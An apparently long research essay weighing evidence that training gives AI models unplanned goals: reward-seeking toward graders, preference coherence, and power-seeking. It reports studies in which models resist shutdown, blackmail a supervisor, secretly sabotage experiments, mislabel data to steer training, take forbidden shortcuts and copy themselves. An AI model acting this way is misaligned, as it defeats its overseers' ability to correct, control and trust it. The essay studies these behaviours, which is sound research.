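*General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) proves that general agents must have learned an accurate model for predicting how their environment responds to actions. The theorem covers any agent that can achieve a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals, including ones that take several steps, with only a limited shortfall from the best possible performance. An observer can recover the model from the agent's choices, even if the designers never gave the agent one.

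Suppose a door sometimes opens when the agent pushes it. The observer asks the agent to choose between two goals and achieve one, either at most k openings in 100 pushes or more than k. A competent agent picks whichever is more likely. If it switches from the second goal to the first when k reaches about 70, it is acting as if the door opens 70 percent of the time. The observer can work out the agent's picture of the whole environment by asking many such questions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment.

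The theorem cannot be used to infer what an agent wants, because the observer supplies the goals. Similarly, a taxi driver who can reach any address must know the streets, but we can't infer from this where the driver would go on a day off. Richens and his co-authors contrast their method with planning, which uses a model of the world and a goal to find the right actions, and with inverse reinforcement learning, which uses actions and a model to infer the goal. Their method uses actions and a goal to infer the model.

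A system with a goal of its own would keep working towards the same outcome even when its users or developers wanted something else. In language models, researchers have looked mainly for one such goal, getting a high score from the grader.

### Models that reason about their graders

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) examines part of the reinforcement learning that produced OpenAI's reasoning model o3. This stage aimed only at capabilities and came before any safety training. The paper reports that the model increasingly reasoned about how its work would be graded or monitored. In alignment tests, the share of attempts in which the model mentioned that its alignment was being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although it had not trained on tests of that kind. It also used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for oversight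 outside the scenario. In one test, such reasoning became more common even though the total amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

Later training did not reliably remove the habit of reasoning about oversight. Between the end of this stage and o3's release, its frequency fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent of attempts in a test about falsifying records, but only from 62.1 to 58.3 percent in an impossible programming task. The larger fall could mean that the model stopped thinking about oversight, or only that it stopped writing those thoughts down.

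A model could consider what the grader wants and still do what the user asked. Written reasoning also often doesn't match the final action. Researchers therefore needed to find out whether a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader.

### Opposite beliefs in two copies of a model

A reward-seeking model and an obedient one behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. If the model is pursuing the grader's approval, its behaviour should change when it believes the grader rewards something different.

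The researchers trained the model further on invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, that stated as fact what the grader or some other authority preferred. They used documents because telling the model directly what the grader wants does not work well, as models can recognise this as a test. The documents never described how AI models responded to these preferences, so that the model would have no behaviour to imitate.

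Early attempts gave misleading results because the documents described only one authority's preference. One model had learned to please OpenAI's leadership. When it came to believe EU law required a certain programming style, it adopted the style because it inferred that the leadership would want to obey the law. Similarly, a model that adopted a grader's favourite style might be trying to please its users, if it assumed they shared the grader's preference.

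Højmark and his co-authors therefore made two authorities disagree. They trained one copy of a model to believe that the grader prefers style f and users prefer its opposite, and another copy to believe the reverse. Each side of the disagreement had about 4,600 documents. The measure is

grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f − rate of f when the grader prefers the opposite

Suppose f is a compact way of writing lists in Python. A model that uses it 70 percent of the time in the first copy and 30 percent in the second has a grader gap of 40 points. If the model followed the users instead, the gap would be negative. If it tended to write compact code regardless of grader or users, it would use f equally often in both copies, and the gap would be zero.

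When combining results, the researchers replaced each rate p with its log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). Otherwise a model that already used one style almost all the time would have little room to show a preference.

### Checking the measurement

To test the method on models whose favoured authority was already known, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified the favoured authority in all three. In the grader-pleasing version, the gap between the grader and users was 81 points.

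The method did less well with the user-pleasing version, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tests. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader and the user-pleasing version did so less. This is plausible, but it means the method is better at detecting changes in a model than at establishing which authority the model puts first.

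A more independent check used two models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Both had learned to cheat on programming tasks by editing the tests. The invented documents never mentioned this trick. Averaged over comparisons with users, leadership and EU law, the grader gap for list-writing style was:

| Model | Before learning to cheat | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
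| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

Learning only to edit tests should not make a model favour the style a grader prefers. The large rise for gpt-oss-120b therefore suggests that rewarding one kind of cheating produced a broader tendency to please graders. The smaller rise for Kimi K2.5 matched Redwood's impression that this model had internalised the training less.

### The grader gap in o3

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, of o3 from the capabilities stage. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint with different beliefs about programming style and tested them on 14 sets of tasks. On average, the grader gap grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whether the opposing authority was users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. The gaps changed much less when neither authority was the grader, so the model had not just become more responsive to authorities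 in general.

The increase was clear on short Python tasks and in a test about keeping promises, but results were mixed on two of the other original task sets. In one of these, which combined programming with ethical dilemmas, the model's preference for the grader over users probably fell.

Programming style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. One copy came to believe that the grader rewards completing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other believed the reverse. In the test, the model could finish its task only with a certain editing tool. To get the access rights it needed, it had to promise a supervisor that it would never use that tool. The model broke its promise this often:

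| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points, or from about 0.75 to 4.2 in log-odds. A second test, in which the model had to falsify records to succeed, showed the same pattern.

The late checkpoint already broke its promise in most attempts before reading any of the documents. The belief that the grader rewards completion barely changed this rate, but the belief that it rewards honesty made the model keep its promise. Reinforcement learning had therefore made the model's honesty depend much more on what it expected the grader to reward, so a test that visibly rewards honesty would make such a model look trustworthy.

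### How much the o3 result proves

The late checkpoint meets the definition of goal-directed behaviour, since it acted differently when its beliefs about the results of its actions changed. Nobody had intended to give it the goal of pleasing graders against its developers' wishes. Because the checkpoint had no safety training, the experiment is a fair test of what happens by default, but the result is a poor guide to the finished product.

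Part of the increase might reflect better recall, since later checkpoints mentioned the implanted beliefs more often in their reasoning. The increase remained when the researchers repeated the analysis using only attempts in which the model recalled the preferences correctly. But this check is weak, because in the ten sets of tasks they had added to the original four, it left at most 1.1 percent of the earliest checkpoint's attempts. All the checkpoints could state the beliefs accurately when asked directly, which is some evidence against the recall explanation.

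The evidence also comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The effect did not appear when vigji looked for it in the open model Olmo 3, which could mean either that Olmo's training produced no reward-seeking or that the method did not work on Olmo. Højmark and his co-authors had to adjust their documents many times to get reliable results, and they concede that a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

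Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. These findings support the idea that models use beliefs about graders during training, but they do not show whether models would side with a grader against their developers.

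The measurement cannot distinguish a schemer from a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake, because both would change their behaviour when their beliefs about the grader changed. The result also does not show that the model pursues anything once grading stops, which matters most for the rest of the drift claim.

### Findings that would confirm or refute unplanned goals

Training on more varied levels stopped the coin agent from simply running right, because running right earns less reward when the coin is moved. This result is compatible with the prediction in *Physics of RL* that more varied training will make reward-seeking more likely. A competent reward-seeker works out what each new grader rewards, so it scores well in new environments too. Varied training can therefore remove a goal that substitutes for reward, but not the pursuit of reward itself.

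Researchers could test the prediction by training copies of one model with the same total computation but different numbers of environments, and measuring the grader gap at regular intervals. The copies would need the same starting point because, as Geodesic emphasises, small early differences can grow during training. The graders would also need to make mistakes equally often in every run. Otherwise, a run with more environments might produce more reward-seeking only because it contained more opportunities to cheat. Trait Selection Decomposition could help show which training pressures were responsible.

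If the grader gap grew faster in the more varied runs, that would support the claim that ordinary training produces this goal without anyone intending it. The evidence would be stronger if the gap also grew with graders that rarely rewarded bad work, because developers could not solve the problem just by correcting their tests. If the gap stayed the same or shrank as variety increased, the proposed mechanism would be wrong, at least for models like these. The increase in o3 would then need another explanation, such as particular faulty graders or the model's growing knowledge of how developers train AI.

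Replication matters as much as the mechanism. If the grader gap grew in most large training runs at several companies and persisted after their safety training, unplanned reward-seeking would be hard to dispute. If it appeared only in runs whose graders often rewarded cheating, and disappeared after ordinary safety training, the o3 result would look more like the coin experiment, a real failure that is fairly easy to fix.

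## Evidence on whether behaviour grows more consistent with capability

A model might acquire an unplanned goal but pursue it only occasionally. The second step of the drift claim predicts that more capable systems will act more consistently as if they were pursuing a single goal. Researchers have tested this in language models by checking whether a model's choices fit a single preference ranking, whether its mistakes tend in one direction, and whether it uses its full abilities on the task.

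### Fitting a utility function to choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10 percent fall in global poverty. The models could answer only "A" or "B", and the researchers repeated each question and swapped the order of the options.

They then looked for numbers that would reproduce the answers. In their statistical model, the utility of an outcome varies around an average μ with variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

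Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. If x and y have average utilities of 2 and 1 and variances of 0.5 each, the model should choose x with probability Φ(1), or about 84 percent.

The fitted utilities predicted choices more accurately in larger models, and circular preferences, the kind that money pumps exploit, were rarer. If choices were made by coin flip, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would produce a cycle, because two of the eight possible patterns of choice are circular. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent did. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its prizes, which the expected-utility theorem requires it to equal. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models chose their highest-utility option more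 than 60 percent of the time.

However, a model can rank outcomes consistently without having a goal. The outcomes included an asteroid devastating the Earth and a gift of $10. A model that had only learned what people tend to value would rank these consistently, and more so the more it had learned. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models' utilities resembled one another more closely, and suggested overlapping pre-training data as the reason. This finding fits the view that training data determines what a system becomes at least as well as it fits the drift claim.

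Other preferences are harder to attribute to common opinion. GPT-4o's fitted utilities imply that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, which presumably nobody at OpenAI wanted.

### Order and wording

Answers to forced choices can depend on how a question presents the options. When GPT-4o had no strong preference, it often picked whichever option was labelled A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured B. Mazeika and his co-authors interpret this as an expression of indifference. For example, when GPT-4o chose between a car and $3,000, it answered "A" whichever came first, but it reliably took $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Averaging the two orders turns "always A" into a 50–50 preference, and this made the utilities fit much better.

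The example does not establish that GPT-4o was indifferent, though, because it does not show whether a few extra dollars would have settled the choice. If they would not have, GPT-4o had one of Thornley's preferential gaps, which averaging makes look the same as indifference.

The researchers also translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them and relabelled the options. The rankings of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini hardly changed. This is a good answer to the complaint about superficial wording, at least for those two models, but it does not address the restriction to two answers. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that when models may decline to choose between values in a concrete situation, many often reply that it depends or that they have no preference. The match between the models' stated preferences and their choices also varied greatly depending on which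 answers were available. Forcing a choice can therefore make a model appear to rank all the options when it has preferences between only some of them.

Models can also give inconsistent answers when the type of question changes. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had models estimate how much a person would pay for various items, and what payment would leave that person indifferent to exchanging one for another. If the person would pay $80 for headphones and $50 for a lamp, a $30 payment should make them indifferent to exchanging the headphones for the lamp. No single utility function could faithfully reproduce the answers. The models were estimating somebody else's preferences, so the results are only indirect evidence about the models' own preferences.

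### Choices with consequences

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova et al., 2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. When the models chose between questions to answer, the more capable ones had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. Part of this trend came from weaker models that mostly chose by position. If the order of the options is random, a model that always takes the first one is in effect choosing at random, which produces cycles. Without the models that had a strong position bias, the correlation was −0.60. For a second set of tasks, from professional work, it was only −0.25, which could easily be chance.

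Wang and colleagues prefer the figures that include every model, because they consider choosing an option by its position incoherent, whatever the cause. Mazeika's team treated the same behaviour as indifference and averaged it out. Both approaches are defensible, but the size of the trend depends on which is used, so the trend is weak support for a general law.

The study also found preferences that developers had no obvious reason to want. Models were more likely to choose the shorter version of a task when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This difference grew with capability, even after the researchers controlled for output length. It is a modest example of an unplanned preference becoming stronger. The researchers had no access to the models before post-training, so they could not tell which stage of training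 caused the preference.

If such preferences were goals, a model should work harder for an outcome it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models. They fitted utilities to the models' choices about policies and about whose lives to save, which varied by nationality, religion and species. The utilities predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged the entries without seeing which outcome was at stake.

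| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first |
| --- | --- |
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to try hard against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The others show that the models could vary the quality of their work and that the judges could detect the difference. The models may not have believed the sponsor was real, but they did worse work when the prize would fund harmful outcomes, so they did not simply ignore its purpose. These rankings seem closer to opinions than to motives. A model with GPT-4o's exchange rate between nationalities would be biased, which matters if it advises a health ministry, but it would not necessarily be trying to bring anything about.

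### The hot mess hypothesis

The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) predicted the opposite, that more intelligent agents behave less coherently, and called this the hot mess theory of intelligence. He argued that acting only in pursuit of one fixed goal is a very strong constraint, and that it becomes harder to satisfy as a system grows more complex. People, for example, are the cleverest animals, yet they constantly undermine their own plans.

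For a pilot test, he recruited acquaintances with research experience in neuroscience or machine learning. Some of them drew up a list of 60 entities, which included animals and other organisms, well-known people, organisations and AI models. Five volunteers ranked the list by intelligence and six others ranked it by coherence. Within each category, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

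Sohl-Dickstein cautioned that this evidence was limited because the group was small, its members had similar backgrounds, and they disagreed widely about coherence. He added that a crow may be just as coherent as a sea anemone but do more things that people don't understand. He also noted that a less coherent agent can be more effective. If effectiveness is roughly capability multiplied by the fraction of it that serves one aim, an agent with a capability of 10 and a fraction of 0.8 has an effectiveness of 8, while one with a capability of 100 and a fraction of 0.3 has an effectiveness of 30.

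### Consistent and random error

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced these opinions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the co-authors. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into a consistent part and a random part:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is the spread of its answers around their average. Suppose two models estimate a length that is really 50 centimetres, and each gives one of two answers equally often:

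| Model | Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Variance's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller | 52 or 56 | 16 | 4 | 20 | 20% |
| Larger | 50 or 52 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |

The researchers call the last column "error-incoherence". It is higher for the larger model, although that model has less of both kinds of error. For multiple-choice questions they used a similar formula based on probabilities, and for programming tasks they recorded which tests each attempt passed.

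Variance was most clearly related to the length of reasoning. In Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, it made up more of the error on questions that took longer to reason about. Such questions are also harder, so Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. Variance made up a larger share of the error in the longer attempts, though accuracy differed little. But letting models reason for longer slightly reduced that share in every model except Sonnet 4. An unusually long attempt may therefore be a sign that the model is struggling, rather than the cause of its inconsistency. On an open-ended question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every attempt. A model with a stable goal of survival would be expected to respond more consistently.

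Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on every group of questions, but whether their errors became more consistent depended on the questions' difficulty. On the easy questions, variance fell faster than bias as model size increased, so the remaining errors became more consistent. On the hardest questions, variance fell more slowly, and its share of the error stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy.

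In a more controlled experiment, the researchers trained networks of various sizes to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks came closer to that point, and bias fell much faster than variance as size increased. The networks learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. This is the opposite of what one would fear from a learned optimiser with the wrong objective.

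Random error is also easier to remove than bias. Averaging the answers from E independent attempts divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged, so four attempts by the smaller model in the table would reduce its variance from 4 to 1. This works for answering questions but not for irreversible actions.

### Does random error make a system safe?

Anthropic, where some of the researchers worked, summarised the alternative to systematic misalignment as "unpredictable, self-undermining behavior". *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the share of error due to variance does not measure such behaviour. Nearly all the error of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 counts as incoherent, even though the model is almost perfect. The same measure rates a broken model as perfectly coherent if it gives the same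 answer to everything.

The objection is sound because the measure describes the errors a model still makes, not how well it pursues a goal when it succeeds. Another objection in the critique is that the paper leaves little room for schemers. A schemer's harmful acts would show up as bias if anyone measured them, but it would answer examination questions correctly.

Hägele and his co-authors acknowledge a related limit. They divide bias into a model's failure to do what training rewarded and the gap between what training rewarded and what developers wanted. They believe their tasks had no meaningful gap of this kind. Where one exists, they worry that it would come to dominate, because the other sources of error shrink as models improve. This case matters most for the drift claim, and they did not test it. The o3 experiment with opposite beliefs about the grader tested something like it, and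 the later checkpoint's behaviour followed the grader more consistently.

### How fully models use their abilities

A model can fail because it lacks an ability or because it does not bother to use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated the two. If R is a model's average score, R₀ the score from acting at random and R* the score it would get by making full use of its abilities, then

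goal-directedness = (R − R₀) ÷ (R* − R₀)

In one task, a model had to choose two blocks to make the tallest possible tower, with only a noisy tool for measuring them. Two random blocks would average 15 centimetres. If a model measures well enough to average 17 but its towers average 16, its goal-directedness is 0.5, because it achieves half the gain it is capable of. To find the height a model could reach, R*, the researchers tested each skill separately and simulated a model that used all of them. A weak model can score 1 if it makes full use of the skills it has.

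Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash coming closest. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking them. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but did not make it fully goal-directed.

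The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the measure captures a stable property. But the ranking had little to do with ability. GPT-4o, for example, was excellent at building specified towers when that was the whole task, but no better than the other models when it also had to plan them. Everitt and colleagues tested only goals stated in the prompt, and they left out reasoning models, which tended to invent the environment's responses. Because reinforcement learning on long tasks has expanded so much, their results provide little evidence about current systems.

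In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well a reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b, found its way through grids of up to 15 by 15 squares. The model made optimal moves less often in grids that were larger or had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the model was responding to the task and not to familiar layouts.

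Arghal and colleagues tested how a model moved through a grid to reach a goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of attempts, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. The model also had a rough internal map of the grid, and its moves were broadly consistent with that map. Some moves that look aimless may therefore be sensible steps towards the goal on a mistaken map, which a test of behaviour alone would miss. Because the study covered only one model, it could not measure whether behaviour grows more consistent with capability.

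Work on "goal drift" comes closer to providing one. Here the term means that an agent gradually abandons the goal in its instructions, which is almost the opposite of drifting toward pursuing goals. *Technical Report* (2025) found some goal drift in every agent it examined over long tasks with competing goals, and large differences between agents of different capability. The newer agents in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) were better at keeping to their goal, which was to maximise profits in a simulated hedge fund, and mostly did so under pressure to do otherwise. But when they took over from a weaker agent that had already strayed, they often continued in its direction instead of returning to the original goal.

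### Which trends would settle the matter

The studies can all be right, because they measure different things. A tennis player may try as hard as she can to win and still miss in random directions. As she improves, her consistent faults may disappear first, so that chance accounts for a larger share of her remaining errors, but that wouldn't mean she had lost interest in winning. A bored employee may have firm views about which projects matter but do the minimum on all of them.

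Researchers could test whether goal pursuit grows stronger with capability by repeating Zhou and Ackerman's experiment on increasingly capable models from the same family. Better-fitting utilities alone would not confirm that it does. If work for high-ranked outcomes began to win clearly more often, approaching the 77 percent that an explicit instruction produces, preferences would be starting to motivate behaviour. If the figure stayed near 50 percent while the utilities fitted ever better, the most cited evidence for this part of the drift claim would no longer support it.

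When measuring errors, the size of the consistent part matters more than its share of the total, and the tasks should be ones where the grader rewards something developers do not want. Sohl-Dickstein proposed treating a joint rise in intelligence and coherence as a warning sign. This would be most worrying if bias towards what the grader rewards grew from one model to the next while random error shrank. If errors on long tasks stayed inconsistent even as models became much more capable, that would count against the drift claim.

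Rising goal-directedness in Everitt's sense is the trend most likely to appear, since companies train for it. It would confirm that models more fully pursue the goals people give them. It would support drift only if models also became persistent in ways that training hadn't rewarded, for instance if more capable models more often continued a task after the user had cancelled it.

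## Evidence on whether models seek power unasked

Access, money and more time to run help with most tasks, so a model that is only trying to finish its task can look as if it is seeking power. To test the third step of the drift claim, researchers must find out whether models seek these resources without being asked, and whether they do so for the current task or for later use. Much of the debate began with experiments in which models faced shutdown.

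### Palisade's shutdown tests

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, had thirteen leading models work through a list of maths problems. Each model ran a command to get the next problem, and partway through it learned that running the command again would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it went on to answer later problems. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

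An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate of resistance to 0 percent in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 percent when the researchers told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

Thorstad does not find the first result surprising, because the models had a task to complete and no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. He also warns against generalising from one study of one harmless task, in which most of the persistent resistance came from a single model. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, describes refusal to shut down as one proxy for power-seeking. The proxy is loose because a model that keeps running for a few more maths problems gains hardly any ability to bring about other outcomes.

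### How much ambiguity explains

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, from July 2025, offers a simpler explanation for the resistance. The models had conflicting orders, to finish the problems and to accept shutdown, and could not tell which mattered more. The researchers built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of these conditions:

| What the model knew | How often it complied |
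| --- | --- |
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| It must allow shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown comes before every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after it has finished the task | 100% |

The researchers counted anything other than running the command immediately as a failure to comply, so not all of the other 93 percent of runs in the first row involved sabotage of the shutdown. Often the model tried to submit its answers early or save its results. When it failed to comply in the second condition, it always referred in its reasoning to completing its main task or keeping its progress. With instructions that clearly put shutdown first, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 of their runs.

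The experiment does not rule out rare resistance. A model that resisted 0.3 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of completing 1,000 runs without resisting, because 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The researchers accept that a mild preference for survival is possible. But a strong survival drive should have been visible when the model learned that a newer one would replace it.

A commenter on the study objected that a model can obey a clear order and still reason in the way instrumental convergence describes. The model in the study may have reasoned that staying on would help, but given more weight to the instruction. Developers cannot write an instruction against every useful but unwanted action, and the commenter expected this reasoning to become stronger as companies train models on longer tasks.

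One of the researchers replied that "narrow" instrumental convergence was enough to explain the results, meaning that a model resists because shutdown would interrupt a particular task, not because training has given it a general tendency to preserve itself. The commenter answered that narrow reasoning was what worried him, since a model need only apply it to more and more tasks. The drift claim predicts such reasoning, so the original resistance slightly supports it. But the claim also requires the reasoning to override clear instructions, which never happened in DeepMind's tests.

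### Power-seeking during reinforcement learning

If training on results makes models tend to seek power, that tendency should grow as reinforcement learning proceeds. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (Yufei He and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark, InstrumentalEval, to test whether models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely than others to pursue instrumental goals. Comparing different models cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the models also differ in size, data and many other ways.

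In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested 16 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 on the InstrumentalEval benchmark. The benchmark has 76 scenarios in six categories, including evading shutdown, making copies of oneself and hiding unwanted behaviour. In one scenario, the model is organising a climate conference and notices that influential sceptics plan to attend. It has to say how it would handle this, including any steps that people might not immediately notice. GPT-4o judged whether each response showed the behaviour being tested.

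After fine-tuning on worked examples, the model showed the behaviour in 25 percent of scenarios. The rate rose to 38 percent after training on preferences between answers and peaked at 46 percent after 200 steps of reinforcement learning, then fell to 12 percent by the end. In a version with 32 billion parameters, the rate fell from 36 percent to 22 percent, though the researchers tested only the first and last checkpoints.

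Alparslan and colleagues suggest that a grader that only checks answers to maths and programming problems gives a model little direct reason to acquire resources or protect itself. This is plausible, and it counts against the idea that reinforcement learning always increases power-seeking. But the evidence has several weaknesses:

- The model only described what it would do, and some of the prompts hinted at the answer.
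- A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 88 percent of responses at the final checkpoint but on only 55 percent at the peak, so the height of the peak is uncertain.
- The researchers cut off responses at 1,024 tokens. If later checkpoints reasoned for longer, as models often learn to do, more responses may have ended before reaching a plan.

Olmo 3 may also be an unusually mild case, since it is the model in which vigji found no reward-seeking. Companies now train models on long tasks with software tools, where extra access and running time are much more useful than in a maths problem.

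### Shortcuts in ordinary work

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking computing credits from another team without approval or disabling the controls that were about to end a training run. The prompt never mentioned the shortcut, but the models could find it while they worked. The researchers ran each model three times on every combination of task and conditions, and the models took the shortcut in 86 of the 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent.

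| Condition | Runs in which a model took the shortcut |
| --- | --- |
| Baseline, with the shortcut forbidden | 1.9% |
| Success described as critical | 1.9% |
| Vague rules about the shortcut | 6.7% |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden and official procedure blocked | 17.6% |

The models were much more likely to take the shortcut when it helped, which supports the idea that they acted for instrumental reasons. They usually tried the official procedure first. When that procedure left a team 500 credits short, GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. In the same situation, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. *Lessons from a Chimp* mentions a similar pattern in chess, where models playing a strong program sometimes altered the board, especially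 after learning that they could not win by normal play.

Telling models that success was critical made no difference, so the results do not support the idea that models go to greater lengths when more depends on the outcome. Two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of the cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took the shortcut. In a small follow-up on the tasks with the highest rates, the Gemini models took it in 13 of 18 runs when the official procedure was blocked. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report the obstacle. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of strategic planning against users.

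In *SysAdmin*, Azarm and Wei (2026) had models run a Linux system and looked for signs that the models were preserving themselves, acquiring resources, extending their autonomy or concealing their actions. After correcting for the automated judge's errors, they estimated rates of power-seeking between 0 and about 5 percent, depending on the model. Their method caught every case where they had explicitly prompted for power-seeking, though spontaneous power-seeking might be subtler and harder to catch. They also found that models resisted changes to their goals more often than they sought power as the benchmark measured it. This finding fits Bostrom's thesis better than the low rates of power-seeking do, since his list of convergent means includes keeping one's goals unchanged.

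### From blackmail to sabotage

Models have behaved much worse in scenarios that researchers designed to elicit harmful behaviour. In *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study, Anthropic gave 16 leading models harmless goals and access to email at fictional companies, then made harmful behaviour the only way to achieve the goal or avoid replacement. In the best-known case, Claude 4 read that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic said at the time that it had seen no such behaviour in real deployments.

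Later models do much better on these tests. Claw Times reports that earlier Claude models misbehaved in up to 96 percent of runs in some scenarios, and that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, from October 2025, has scored perfectly. But developers knew about the blackmail scenarios by then, so researchers needed new ones to find out whether the improvement was general.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put newer models into simulated workplaces to look for other failures. In some cases, a model helped a user do something harmful, such as altering records to hide a suspicious payment. In others, it acted against its user, usually because of a moral objection rather than to protect itself.

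In one scenario, a model working at a fictional AI laboratory has objected to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to report on itself, and the project's leader has overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly tampered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, for example by changing it so that it would have no effect, and intervened openly in eight more. Kimi K2.6 acted secretly once. The other ten models never did in 200 runs, although most of them sometimes intervened openly.

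Another experiment tested whether models would try to influence training. A model had to label whether other models had followed their operators' instructions, and all the examples were refusals on moral grounds, such as refusing to help with mass surveillance. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86 percent of the time if the prompt said that future models would be trained not to behave like the examples labelled "non-compliant", and 17 percent of the time if it said this about examples labelled "compliant". For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 74 and 3 percent. Only the consequences of the label had changed, so the models were using it to protect behaviour they approved of. When they could decline to answer, they mostly did, but Opus 4.8 still gave the wrong label 17 percent of the time.

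Models may also protect one another more directly. In experiments by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model it had previously had good interactions with. Dawn Song, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2026) that the prompts did not stress the importance of completing any task. By contrast, a Google DeepMind team had found that scheming for self-preservation almost vanished without such language. The Berkeley and Santa Cruz researchers suggested to Fortune that models may have learned from human writing to avoid harming others. Resistance to shutdown would then not come from wanting power, which fits the persona account well.

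In the summer study, Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for failures and adjusted their scenarios to particular models. Their results therefore depend on where they looked, and don't show that models have moved on from protecting themselves to protecting their values. They also found one case that looks like survival-seeking. Gemini 3.1 Pro had instructions to accept shutdown gracefully, but its first response was "First, I need to back myself up." It saved its memory files to a public website, and when its operator objected, it kept a secret copy.

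### The 2026 incidents
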